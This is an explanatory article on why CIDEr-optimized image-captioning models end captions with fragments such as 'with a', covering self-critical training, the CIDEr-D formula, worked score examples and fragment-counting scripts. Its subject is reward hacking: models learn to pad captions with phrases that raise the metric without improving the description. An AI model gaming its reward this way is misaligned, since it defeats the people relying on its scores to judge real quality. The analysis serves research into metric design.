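# Dangling and truncated endings in CIDEr-optimized image captions

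## How is a caption model trained, and what does the end token do?

Image captioning means generating a sentence that describes a picture. From 2017 on, researchers commonly trained captioning models in two stages, first on human-written captions and then by reinforcement learning, with a metric called CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr measures how much a generated caption overlaps with human captions of the same image. After the second stage, models often stop mid-phrase. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "a tall building with a clock tower with a", which has a CIDEr score of 160.1. The unfinished words at the end, "with a", are a dangling ending, or fragment.

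The caption scored 160.1, nearly twice what people typically score, though no person would write it. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected one extra human caption for each image in a test set and scored it against the image's other human captions. With five captions to compare against, the extra captions scored 85.4 on the scale that captioning papers normally use. The comparison is loose because 160.1 is the score for a single caption, while 85.4 is for a whole test set.

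### Generating a caption word by word

A captioning model has an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into words. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes a decoder that takes in the image and a start symbol and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program picks one word and feeds it back to the decoder, which computes new probabilities for the next position, given the image and all the words so far.

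There are several ways to choose the words of a caption. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same image can yield a different caption on every run. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial captions and extends each of them. Vinyals and colleagues used a beam of 20, and switching to greedy decoding lowered their score on BLEU, an older overlap metric, by about 2 points.

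The vocabulary also includes an end token, written EOS or END in the papers, and generation stops when the program picks it. Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, add it as one more slot in the decoder's output, beside 8,791 ordinary words for their largest dataset. At every position, the model therefore assigns a probability to stopping as well as to each word, such as "a" or "dog". Nothing in the procedure checks grammar, so the end token can follow any word. Karpathy and Fei-Fei also discard punctuation from the training captions, which leaves the end token as the only sign that a sentence is over.

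Programs usually also cap the caption's length. Vinyals and colleagues describe sampling as running until the end token or "some maximum length". A cap can also leave a phrase unfinished by cutting off a long caption, but it does not explain the clock-tower example. That caption has nine words, and another from the same model, "a person holding a cell phone in a", has eight. A fixed cap would have cut both at the same length, so the decoder must have generated the end token straight after "a".

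### COCO and the Karpathy split

The standard dataset for this work is Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from Flickr. Chen and colleagues paid crowd workers to caption them, with instructions to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, never begin a sentence with "There is", and use at least eight words. Most images have five of these reference captions, and metrics score a model's output by comparing it with them.

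COCO has 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images with public references. The references for the test images are private, so researchers upload their generated captions to an evaluation server, which returns the scores. The server removes punctuation from both the generated and reference captions before comparing them.

For everyday experiments, most papers use the Karpathy split, which comes from Karpathy and Fei-Fei. It divides the 123,287 images in COCO's training and validation sets into 113,287 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, all with public references. Papers often call scores on the Karpathy test images "offline" and scores from the server "online".

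### What cross-entropy training teaches about endings

In the first stage the model learns to predict each next word of the reference captions. For an image *I* with a reference caption whose tokens are $w^*_1, \dots, w^*_T$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid I, w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Each term is small when the model gives the correct next token a high probability and large when it does not. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6.

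The last token, $w^*_T$, is the end token, so each reference caption gives one example of where to stop and, at every earlier position, an example of where to continue. With five captions for each of 113,287 images, there are more than 566,000 examples of correct stopping. After "with a", the correct next token is a word such as "clock" or "large", and almost never the end token. Because the probabilities at each position must add up to one, raising the probability of "clock" takes probability away from the end token.

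Guo and colleagues trained two models with cross-entropy alone and measured the bad-ending rate, the share of captions that end in a fragment. It was 0.0 for both, so whatever causes the fragments is introduced in the second stage of training.

Researchers still wanted a second training stage, for two reasons. First, during cross-entropy training the model always sees the human-written beginning of a caption, but at test time it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Second, the training loss differs from the benchmark metrics, so a model can get better at predicting the next word without a matching gain in CIDEr.

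### CIDEr as a reward

CIDEr breaks a caption into n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words, measures how well they match the n-grams of each reference caption, and averages the results. An n-gram that occurs in the references of few images gets a high weight (its idf weight), so "clock tower" counts more than "of a". Training and benchmarks normally use CIDEr-D, a variant with a length penalty and a cap on repeated n-grams. Scores can go well above 100, so they are not percentages.

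Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) point out in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* that CIDEr does not check whether the sentence as a whole is well formed. Good grammar raises the score only to the extent that short stretches of the caption match human-written text.

CIDEr is hard to train on directly because it scores the words of a finished caption. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually changes none of those words, so the score provides no gradient for ordinary training to follow. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model generate captions, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more probable.

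### Self-critical training, with one step worked through

The method that caught on is self-critical sequence training, or SCST, from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. For each training image the current model generates one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding. The greedy caption is the baseline, the result the model would give at test time. The program scores both against the references and changes the parameters in the direction

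$$\big(r(\text{sample}) - r(\text{greedy})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{sample})$$

Here *r* is the CIDEr-D score, and the second factor is the direction that makes the sampled caption more probable. The bracket is positive when the sample scores higher than the greedy caption, which makes the sample more likely, and negative when it scores lower, which makes the sample less likely.

Suppose the greedy caption is "a dog standing on a beach" with a reward of 0.90, and the sampled caption is "a dog running on a beach" with a reward of 1.20. These rewards and the probabilities below are invented. The log-probability of the sample is a sum of seven terms, one for each of the six words and one for the end token, and training multiplies each term by the reward difference, 0.30. Rennie and colleagues also derive the effect on the decoder's raw outputs, the numbers it converts into probabilities.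 The push on a sampled token's raw output is the reward difference multiplied by (1 − the token's current probability).

| Sampled token | Probability before the step | Credit | Push on its raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| dog | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| running | 0.20 | +0.30 | +0.24 |
| on | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| a | 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| beach | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
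| end token | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.03 |

Only "running" differs from the greedy caption, so that word accounts for the whole gain, yet every token gets the same credit. "Running" gets the largest push only because its probability was low to begin with. If the two rewards were swapped, every sign in the table would flip, and the end token would become slightly less likely after "beach", even though there was nothing wrong with stopping there.

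The same calculation applies to a sampled caption that stops after "with a". If that caption scores higher than the greedy one, the training step makes the end token more probable after "with a", even though cross-entropy training made it unlikely there. Whether the caption scores higher depends on CIDEr and on whether the reward counts the end token as a word, a detail Rennie and colleagues describe as crucial.

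Rennie and colleagues also tried assigning credit more finely, with a separate baseline for each word. The model keeps the sampled caption up to that word and completes the rest greedily, and the score of the resulting caption is the baseline. This brought no significant further gain on COCO, and the version with one score for the whole caption became the usual one.

### Why the field adopted it

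In April 2017 the best CIDEr score on the COCO server was 104.9. Rennie and colleagues reached 114.7 by combining the predictions of four models in an ensemble. On the Karpathy test images, their simplest model scored 90.9 after cross-entropy training and 106.3 after SCST, both with greedy decoding. SCST also improved metrics outside the reward, raising BLEU-4 from 28.6 to 31.9, ROUGE-L from 52.3 to 54.3 and METEOR from 24.1 to 25.5. Other rewards did not work as well across all the metrics. Training on METEOR raised METEOR slightly further, to 25.9, but lowered CIDEr to 80.5.

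SCST also took little extra computation. Earlier methods trained an additional component to estimate the expected reward, and SCST replaces it with one extra greedy pass through the model. By 2020 SCST was the standard way to train captioners, according to *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020). Luo changed only the baseline, sampling five captions per image and comparing each with the average reward of the other four. With a Transformer decoder, this raised CIDEr from 126.6 to 129.6.

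### How captioners are trained now

Most current captioners are large vision-language models, which are general-purpose language models that also take images as input. Developers usually fine-tune them on example captions, as *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes, typically still with token-by-token cross-entropy loss. If they then use reinforcement learning, a common algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of captions for each image and compares each caption's score with the group's average, which works much like Luo's baseline.

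The rewards have changed more than the algorithm. Yang and colleagues give a caption to a language model that cannot see the image, ask it multiple-choice questions about the picture, and use its accuracy as the reward. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar question-answering reward with a judge model's check that each statement in the caption is true of the image. The newest example, *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), applies GRPO to Qwen3-VL-4B, with a reward from a checklist and a judge model. *Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists further options, including an image-text similarity score and a test of whether the caption can retrieve its own image from a collection. These captions are far longer than COCO's. The length penalty in *CapRL++* starts only above 2,048 tokens, and Yang and colleagues consider overlap with reference texts a poor measure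 of such descriptions.

Some smaller, specialized models still use the older recipe. *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a COCO captioner with cross-entropy and then with CIDEr-D as the reward. *MGRL-RSCC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses SCST for captions that describe changes between two aerial or satellite images of the same place. It keeps the cross-entropy loss alongside SCST, and CIDEr is one of five rewards. It strips the end token from the caption before computing CIDEr.

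## What do the unfinished captions look like, and how common are they?

A dangling ending usually follows a complete description. In "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a", the first eight words would make a good caption, but the model adds "on a" and stops. Guo and colleagues list this caption with a CIDEr score of 146.5. The same model also produced "a person holding a cell phone in a" (132.4) and "a bow of soup with carrots and a" (118.5; "bow" is in the original). Without the last two words, each of these is an ordinary caption, and so is the clock-tower example (160.1).

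Unfinished captions end in a small set of phrases. Rennie and colleagues reported "with a" and "and a" in 2016. In *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, Li, Chen and Liu (2019) describe the pattern as a preposition followed by "a", and their chart of endings on COCO test images includes "of a", "on a", "and a" and "to a". Two of their captions end with several fragments in a row, "in a of a" and "with a in the".

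### Fragments that outscore human captions

Li and colleagues compare four unfinished captions with a human caption of the same image. They report CIDEr without the usual multiplication by 100, so 1.48 in the table below corresponds to 148 on Guo and colleagues' scale.

| Generated caption | CIDEr | Human caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| a little girl holding a cat in a of a | 1.48 | girl with a yellow shirt holding a small cat | 1.39 |
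| a red fire hydrant in the snow with a | 2.57 | a fire hydrant and sign covered in snow | 2.10 |
| a street sign on a pole with a in the | 1.21 | a no bicycles, skates or skateboards sign on a pole | 0.94 |
| a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a | 1.80 | a modern looking bathroom has a toilet and a sink | 1.05 |

The human caption of the street sign is the most informative of the eight because it gives the sign's meaning, yet it has the lowest score, probably because few other people described the sign in those words. Li and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so the table does not show how often a fragment scores higher than a human caption.

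A fragment can still score well below a finished phrase. For another bathroom photograph, Li and colleagues score captions from several models by the sum of CIDEr and SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relations in two captions. The model trained only by reinforcement learning produced "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a", which scored 1.76. A second model's caption ended with "and a" and scored 1.87. A third model's ended with "and a shower" and scored 2.46, higher than the fragments because all five reference captions mention a shower.

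### How often they occur, and what deleting them costs

Guo and colleagues measured the bad-ending rate after SCST of two models, one without attention and one with it. Attention lets the decoder weigh different regions of the image at each word. They then deleted the unfinished endings and scored the captions again.

| Model | CIDEr after cross-entropy | CIDEr after SCST | Bad-ending rate after SCST | CIDEr with fragments deleted |
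|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 89.8 | 101.8 | 46.4% | 96.1 |
| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 43.7% | 100.8 |

Nearly half the captions ended in a fragment, compared with none after cross-entropy training alone. Hu and colleagues later found a rate of about 50% with a Transformer, a newer type of model, so the problem is not limited to older designs.

Deleting the fragments lowered CIDEr by 5.7 points for the model without attention and by 4.9 points for the model with it. These are averages over all captions, including those that had no fragment. Captions that had one lost about 12 points on average for the model without attention and about 11 for the model with it.

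SCST had raised CIDEr by 12.0 and 10.6 points, so the fragments account for almost half of the gain in both models. If the models had never learned to add fragments, they might have reached a different score than they do with the fragments removed, because training might have taught them to end with something useful instead, as in the bathroom caption with the shower.

The other metrics also fell once the fragments were gone. For the attention model, BLEU-4 dropped from 32.3 to 30.8, ROUGE-L from 53.8 to 53.1, and METEOR from 25.2 to 24.1. That METEOR score is slightly below the 24.8 the model had before SCST. The model without attention also ended slightly below its original METEOR score, with 24.2 before SCST, 24.6 after it, and 23.9 once the fragments were gone.

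Guo and colleagues report a much higher bad-ending rate for the attention model on the COCO server, 72.7%, and do not explain the jump from 43.7%. The server uses different images and, in this test, 40 reference captions per image, but the number of references cannot be the cause because the model does not use them when it generates a caption. The rates near 50% have more support than the 72.7%, which is a single measurement.

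Fragments can also appear without CIDEr training, though far less often. In *Polishing Network for Decoding of Higher-Quality Diverse Image Captions*, Zheng, Li and Wang (2022) generated several captions for each of 1,000 test images and counted those ending in "of", "on", "in", "with" or "a". They mention no CIDEr reward when describing the training. They found 38 such captions with a variant of beam search and 166 with random sampling, which sometimes picks an improbable word or stops at an improbable point.

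Zheng and colleagues do not report how many captions these counts come from. The smallest sets in their comparisons of these methods have five captions per image, or 5,000 in all. At that size, 166 bad endings would be 3.3% of the captions and 38 would be 0.8%.

### Counting fragments by the last word

Researchers often count fragments with a short function called count_bad, from an evaluation script named *eval_utils.py*. The function splits the caption at the spaces and compares the last word with a list of 17:

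- **articles:** a, an, the
- **prepositions and similar words:** in, for, at, of, with, before, after, on, upon, near, to
- **verbs:** is, are, am

It returns 1 if the last word is on the list and 0 otherwise. The script averages the results over all captions and saves the rate alongside CIDEr and the other metrics.

The script comes with self-critical.pytorch, an open-source captioning project, and *Controlling Length in Image Captioning* (2020) cites the script as its measure of bad endings. Guo and colleagues built their models on the same project, although they describe their count in terms of phrases such as "with a" and "on a". A longer copy of *eval_utils.py*, extended to a second dataset, has the same list, including a redundant line that adds "the" a second time.

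The list leaves out several words that can end a fragment, including "and", "by", "from", "his" and "her". *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports the caption "a girl is applying makeup to her", which count_bad would not flag. Adding "her" to the list would wrongly flag finished phrases such as "a dog standing next to her".

These gaps probably matter little for COCO captions. Hu and colleagues found that 89.8% of their fragments end in "a", so a list containing only that word would catch about nine in ten.

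The function can also flag correct captions. "A living room with the television on" is complete, but its last word is on the list. Hu and colleagues discuss this ambiguity and still treat a final "on" as a fault, because in their model's output it often belongs to odd phrases such as "a street with a bus on". They add that "on" makes up only a small fraction of the cases. Checking only the last word can't distinguish these two captions, because the difference lies in the words before "on".

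The function misses fragments that end in a full stop, the one punctuation mark that Li and colleagues kept in their captions. If a caption ends with "and a.", the function looks up "a.", which is not on its list. If there is a space before the full stop, it looks up the full stop itself. Either way it returns 0, so a model with many fragments could appear to have none. Anyone using the function on such captions has to strip the full stops first.

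Hu and colleagues use a broader scheme with eight classes. Seven are for captions ending in "in", "a", "of", "the", "with", "on" or "and", and the eighth is for all other fragments, which can include cases such as "makeup to her". A list of words cannot define the eighth class, so someone has to decide whether each phrase is finished. Hu and colleagues do not state what rule they used.

The last word also gives little idea of how long the fragment is. Hu and colleagues note that these classes stand for longer endings such as "and a" and "in front of". A cleaning program that deletes words from the end of a caption until it reaches one that is not on the 17-word list can miss part of the fragment. It would correctly reduce "a little girl holding a cat in a of a" to "a little girl holding a cat". But it would cut "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a" only back to the final "and", which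 is not on the list. The caption would then count as clean while still ending mid-phrase.

### Faults that are easily confused with dangling endings

Reinforcement learning on CIDEr also produces repetition. *CIDEr-R* (2021) gives the example "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror", from a model trained on CIDEr-D. The caption is clumsy, but its last phrase is complete. According to the paper, models are more likely to lengthen captions by repeating words when the reference captions vary widely in length.

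Some papers treat repetition and dangling endings together. Guo and colleagues complain of "repeated trivial patterns, especially at the end of the sequence", by which they mean endings such as "with a" that recur from one caption to the next. *Controlling Length in Image Captioning* separates them, listing "with a" as a bad ending and "a a" as a repeated word. A bad-ending rate counts only bad endings, so a model could score 0% and still produce repetitive captions.

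A noun can also be missing from the middle of a caption. Rennie and colleagues give the example "a bird flying over a body of water with a in the background", which lacks a noun after "with a" but ends normally. CIDEr training did not cause this error, since the caption was the fifth-ranked beam search result from models trained with cross-entropy. Zheng and colleagues note in their supplement that such errors are not confined to the end of a sentence. They consider it impractical to catch them all with hand-written rules, and use their count of final words only as a rough probe.

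The table shows what count_bad would return for each kind of caption.

| Caption | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a person holding a cell phone in a | dangling ending | flagged |
| a girl is applying makeup to her | dangling ending | missed |
| a living room with the television on | none | flagged wrongly |
| a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror | repetition | not flagged |
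| a bird flying over a body of water with a in the background | missing noun | not flagged |

Captions cut off by the length cap are harder to separate from those the model ended itself, because the text can be identical. If a program allows eight words and the model is generating "a person holding a cell phone in a crowded room", the saved caption will end at "in a". The model did not generate an end token there, so raising the cap would address the cause, but changing the reward for the end token would not.

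Captions are usually saved as text, which doesn't show whether the model generated an end token or ran out of positions. For example, the decode_sequence function in *utils.py*, a file from another captioning project, converts the model's tokens into text until it reaches the end token or runs out of positions, then returns only the words. A researcher has to check the original tokens to find out which happened. If only the text is available, the best clue is whether the unfinished captions all have the same length.

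## Why does CIDEr reward an added fragment?

An added fragment can raise a CIDEr-D score by adding n-grams that also occur in the reference captions and by bringing a short caption closer to the references in length. The formula does not depend on whether the last phrase is finished, so a missing final noun does not itself lower the score.

### The CIDEr-D formula

The formula comes from *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014). It starts by giving every n-gram *k* an idf weight:

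$$w_k = \log\frac{|I|}{\mathrm{df}_k}$$

Here |*I*| is the number of images in a collection, and df is the number of those images that have the n-gram in at least one reference caption. The word "a" occurs in the references of almost every image, so its weight is close to zero.

For each n from 1 to 4, the scorer counts the n-grams in a caption and multiplies each count by its weight. The resulting list of numbers is a vector, written $g^n$. Its norm, written $\lVert g^n \rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For a caption *c* with *m* references $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the score for one value of n is

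$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-d_j^2/72}\;\frac{\min\big(g^n(c),\,g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score is the average over the four values of n.

The fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two captions have the same n-grams and 0 if they share none. Each n-gram the caption shares with the reference increases the numerator, but every n-gram in the caption increases the denominator, so unmatched words lower the score. The "min" limits the credit for repetition, a step called clipping, so a caption that uses a phrase three times gets credit for one use if the reference has it once.

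The exponential is the length factor, where *d* is the difference in length between the caption and the reference. The 72 is 2σ², with σ set to 6. The factor is 0.946 for a caption two words shorter than the reference, 0.801 for one four words shorter, and 0.607 for one six words shorter.

When scores are multiplied by 100, as is usual, a caption that perfectly matched every reference would score 1,000. A reported score of 120 therefore means an average similarity of only about 0.12, after the length factor. Most of a good caption's weight is unmatched in any given reference, which matters for fragments.

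The formula published by Vedantam and colleagues divides each n-gram count by the total number of n-grams in the sentence, but the public scorer code, as copied in the captioning library xmodaler, uses raw counts. The division would cancel out in an ordinary cosine, but here clipping happens first, so the difference affects the score. As written, the published formula lowers the similarity further whenever the caption has fewer n-grams than the reference, so padding would raise the score even more. The calculations below follow the code.

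The weights also depend on which images the program uses to compute them. The copy of the CIDEr code in rl4lms, a reinforcement learning library, computes them from whatever references the user supplies. With a single image, every n-gram in its references has a weight of log(1/1), or zero, so the score is zero. In the notes to the official code, Vedantam recommends using saved counts from COCO's validation images when scoring one or a few images.

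### When does an added fragment pay?

The condition below is an original derivation from the formula, not a published result. It makes four assumptions:

- The references all have the same norm and the same length.
- No n-gram occurs twice in a caption.
- The length factor stays fixed, so that its effect can be added separately.
- The end token does not count as a word.

For a fixed n, let $A$ be the sum of the squared weights $w_k^2$ of the caption's n-grams, and let $p_k$ be the share of references that contain n-gram $k$. The matched part of $A$ is then $M = \sum_k p_k w_k^2$, and the average similarity is proportional to $M/\sqrt{A}$.

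A fragment adds new n-grams with a total squared weight of *a*, of which *b* is matched. It raises the similarity if

$$\frac{M+b}{\sqrt{A+a}} > \frac{M}{\sqrt{A}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1+\frac{b}{M} > \sqrt{1+\frac{a}{A}}$$

The square root on the right is always smaller than 1 + *a*/2*A*. The fragment therefore pays whenever

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{M}{A}$$

The left side is the average share of references that contain each new n-gram, weighted by the n-grams' squared weights. The right side is half the share of the caption's squared weight that is already matched. The one-half comes from the square root in the norm. A small new n-gram counts in full in the numerator, but the denominator grows by only about half the percentage by which the caption's squared weight grows. The threshold is lower for larger fragments, and the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.41 if the fragment has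 as much squared weight as the whole caption.

This bar is low for typical captions. If the caption and the references have similar norms, a score of 120 implies a matched share of roughly 0.12, which puts the bar at half that, or 0.06. An n-gram found in just one of five references has a share of 0.20, more than three times as high. The bar is higher for single words because their matched share is larger than that of longer n-grams.

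For a single new n-gram, the idf weight cancels out of *b*/*a*, leaving only the share of references that contain the n-gram. A low idf weight therefore makes the gain smaller but does not turn it into a loss. If "with a" occurs in three of five references, adding it will usually raise the score slightly, however common it is in the rest of the collection.

The condition applies separately to each n, so a fragment can raise the score for single words while lowering it for longer n-grams. The losses come mainly from n-grams that start in the caption and end in the fragment. Adding "with a" after "beach" also adds "beach with", "a beach with" and "on a beach with", which are much rarer than "with a" and so have much higher weights.

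*Vocabulary-Wide Credit Assignment for Training Image Captioning Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) also splits CIDEr-D into a length factor and an n-gram factor. It estimates separately how the score would change if one word replaced another and if the caption's length grew by one while its n-grams stayed the same. The second change is positive whatever the extra word is, provided the caption shares n-grams with its references and is shorter than all of them.

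### A worked example

Suppose five people describe a photograph, each in ten words:

1. a brown dog running on a beach with a stick
2. a wet dog with a stick runs along the shore
3. a large dog playing on a beach near the ocean
4. the dog is running in the sand with a toy
5. a dog carries a piece of wood across the sand

The finished caption is "a dog running on a beach". The second version adds "with a", and the third adds "with a frisbee", which is wrong because the dog has a stick.

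The document frequencies are invented for a collection of 102,400 images, and chosen so that base-2 logarithms give whole numbers. The base does not affect the score. An n-gram that appears in the references of half the images (51,200) has a weight of 1. Each further halving of the number of images adds 1, so an n-gram that appears in the references of 25 images has a weight of 12. The word "a" appears in the references of every image and has a weight of 0.

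In the table below, the brackets give each n-gram's weight and then the number of references that contain it.

| n | Finished caption | Added by "with a" | Added by "frisbee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog (4, 5), running (5, 2), on (1, 2), beach (5, 2) | with (1, 3) | frisbee (6, 0) |
| 2 | a dog (5, 1), dog running (9, 1), running on (8, 1), on a (2, 2), a beach (6, 2) | beach with (8, 1), with a (2, 3) | a frisbee (7, 0) |
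| 3 | a dog running (10, 0), dog running on (10, 1), running on a (9, 1), on a beach (7, 2) | a beach with (9, 1), beach with a (9, 1) | with a frisbee (8, 0) |
| 4 | a dog running on (11, 0), dog running on a (11, 1), running on a beach (10, 1) | on a beach with (10, 1), a beach with a (10, 1) | beach with a frisbee (12, 0) |

For example, the squared weights of the finished caption's two-word n-grams are 25, 81, 64, 4 and 36, which add up to 210. Multiplying each by the share of references that contain that n-gram gives 5, 16.2, 12.8, 1.6 and 14.4, or 50 in total. With a reference norm of 20, the average similarity is 50 / (20 × √210) = 0.173.

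The fragment adds 64 + 4 = 68 to the squared weight and 12.8 + 2.4 = 15.2 to the matched part. The similarity becomes 65.2 / (20 × √278) = 0.196. Adding "frisbee" adds 49 to the squared weight and nothing to the matched part, which lowers the similarity to 0.180.

The next table gives the results for every n. The reference norms are also invented, but they are about what ten-word captions would have with weights like these.

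| | Reference norm | Finished | + "with a" | + "with a frisbee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 11 | 0.404 | 0.408 | 0.330 |
| n = 2 | 20 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| n = 3 | 25 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 0.150 |
| n = 4 | 29 | 0.082 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Average similarity | | 0.196 | 0.222 | 0.193 |
| Length factor | | 0.801 | 0.946 | 0.986 |
| **CIDEr-D × 1,000/10** | | **156.6** | **209.8** | **190.0** |

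The unfinished caption scores highest, 53 points above the finished caption. Even the caption with the wrong noun scores 33 points more than the finished caption, because it keeps the matches from "with a" and is closer in length to the references.

### Why stopping before the noun can be the best bet

A noun usually has a high weight, so adding one can raise or lower the score far more than adding "with a". Suppose "stick", "toy" and the longer n-grams that contain them have the same weights as "frisbee". The caption would score 255.1 if it ended in "with a stick", because two references mention a stick, and 217.8 if it ended in "with a toy", because one reference mentions a toy.

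Stopping after "with a" scores 209.8 for certain. If the model is choosing between "stick" and a noun that matches nothing, naming the object pays on average only if it picks "stick" more than 30% of the time:

$$\frac{209.8-190.0}{255.1-190.0} \approx 0.30$$

If "toy" is the only noun that matches, the model has to pick it more than 71% of the time. The more the human captions disagree about the noun, the less the model gains by naming it. "With a" is safer because people can use it before different nouns.

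If the greedy caption in self-critical training ends in "with a frisbee" when the object is a stick, and the sampled caption stops after "with a", the sample scores 19.8 points higher and training reinforces the early stop. If the model could reliably identify the stick, training would discourage the early stop.

### How much comes from matching and how much from length?

In the example, adding the fragment raises the average similarity by 13% and the length factor by 18%. Most of the gain in similarity comes from the bridging n-grams. If "with" and "with a" were the only n-grams added, the score before the length factor would rise from 195.5 to only 198.1. With the bridging n-grams included, it rises to 221.8.

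This depends on a single reference, which contains "on a beach with a stick". If it had "holding a stick" instead of "with a stick", the finished caption's score would stay the same, but none of the bridging n-grams would match. The table compares both cases with the bar from the derivation.

| n | Bar (half the matched share) | Fragment's share, "with a stick" | Fragment's share, "holding a stick" |
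|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the second case, the fragment meets the threshold only for single words. It lowers the score from 195.5 to 181.6 before the length factor is applied, but raises it from 156.6 to 171.8 afterward, because the finished caption is four words shorter than its references. The same fragment would have lowered the score of a caption already as long as its references.

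Adding a fragment therefore raises the CIDEr score of only some captions. This may partly explain why Hu and colleagues found fragments in only about half of their model's captions, placed by a rule they describe as non-trivial and unpredictable. The formula suggests that fragments should be most common in short captions and after words that people often follow with "with a" or "in a".

The 53-point gain in the example is much larger than the gains in practice. Deleting a fragment lowered the scores of Guo and colleagues' models by about 11 or 12 points per affected caption. The length factor may be large enough to explain all of that drop. According to *CIDEr-R*, COCO references average 10.5 words, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The clock-tower caption has nine words, and deleting "with a" leaves seven. Against a reference of average length, this lowers the length factor from 0.969 to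 0.844, or 13%. For a caption scoring 105, close to the average for the attention model, that would be about 14 points.

This estimate is rough because other captions and references have different lengths. Rescoring the captions without the length factor would show how much of the loss comes from matching.

### Testing the published explanations

Guo and colleagues attribute the fragments to the reward, which they say "biases the learning". The formula supports this view, since a model that maximizes CIDEr-D well will learn to add fragments wherever they raise the score. But they do not identify which part of the metric is responsible. In one of their examples, the fragment raises BLEU as well as CIDEr. BLEU has no idf weights, so those weights cannot be necessary for the effect. Like CIDEr-D, however, BLEU penalizes short captions.

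Li and colleagues argue more specifically that CIDEr penalizes short captions and gives common phrases a low weight, so the model adds common phrases to avoid the length penalty while still matching some of the references. Their claim about length agrees with the formula, and the smaller length penalty accounts for more than half of the gain in the example.

A low weight reduces the gain from a match, but it also reduces the penalty for a miss, so common words are good padding. If no reference had contained "with", adding it would have lowered the single-word similarity by less than 1%, whereas an unmatched "frisbee" lowers it by 19%. This explanation is weakest for the bridging n-grams, which are not common phrases and can lower the score by more than "with a" raises it.

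Hu and colleagues offer a third explanation, that trivial fragments "almost certainly match some parts of any set of references". This is true of phrases such as "with a", but these matches add little to the score by themselves, only 2.6 points in the example. A larger gain therefore needs matching bridges, a caption that is too short, or both.

The padding reads like normal English up to the point where it stops because of how the scorer weights n-grams that are missing from the reference collection. The three explanations don't fully account for this. In the xmodaler code, a missing n-gram gets the highest possible weight, the same as one that occurs for a single image. In the example that weight is 16.6. If the model padded its caption to "a dog running on a beach a a", and none of the six new n-grams of two or more words occurred in the collection, the score would drop to 146.8, about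 10 points below the finished caption, even with the better length factor. Padding raises the score only if its short word sequences occur in human captions, as those in "on a beach with a" do.

### Why the safeguards against gaming do not help

The "D" in CIDEr-D stands for "Defended", according to Vedantam's notes to the code. Vedantam and colleagues expected that optimizing an algorithm for CIDEr could produce captions that scored high but that people would judge poor. They made three changes to prevent this, and Chen and colleagues adopted the resulting metric for the COCO server. Rennie and colleagues nevertheless found that fragments accounted for most of the gains from training on CIDEr-D when the end token did not count as a word.

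The first change in CIDEr-D was to stop reducing words to their stems. The original CIDEr treats "fishes" and "fishing" as the same word, so a caption can use the wrong form without losing points. The change does not affect fragments, because "with" and "a" are already in the right form.

The second change was the length factor. Vedantam and colleagues had noticed that the original metric sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated words the model was confident about. The length factor lowers the scores of such sentences, but it also penalizes a caption that is four words too short as much as one that is four words too long. It therefore rewards adding words to a short caption. A fragment usually adds only two or three words, which rarely makes a short caption too long.

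*CIDEr-R* reports repetition that brought captions close to the length of their references, which is separate evidence that the length factor encourages padding. On a Portuguese dataset whose references average 37.8 words, one model's caption used the word for "houses" six times. The paper's metric makes the length penalty depend on the reference's length and reduces the penalty's influence. For a ten-word reference, lengthening a caption from six words to eight would raise its score by about 2% through length alone, compared with 18% under CIDEr-D.

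The third change was clipping. Vedantam and colleagues saw that a model could get around the length factor by repeating high-confidence words until the caption was long enough. With clipping, the extra copies get no credit but still increase the caption's norm. In the finished example caption, counting "beach" twice instead of once would lower the single-word similarity by 31%.

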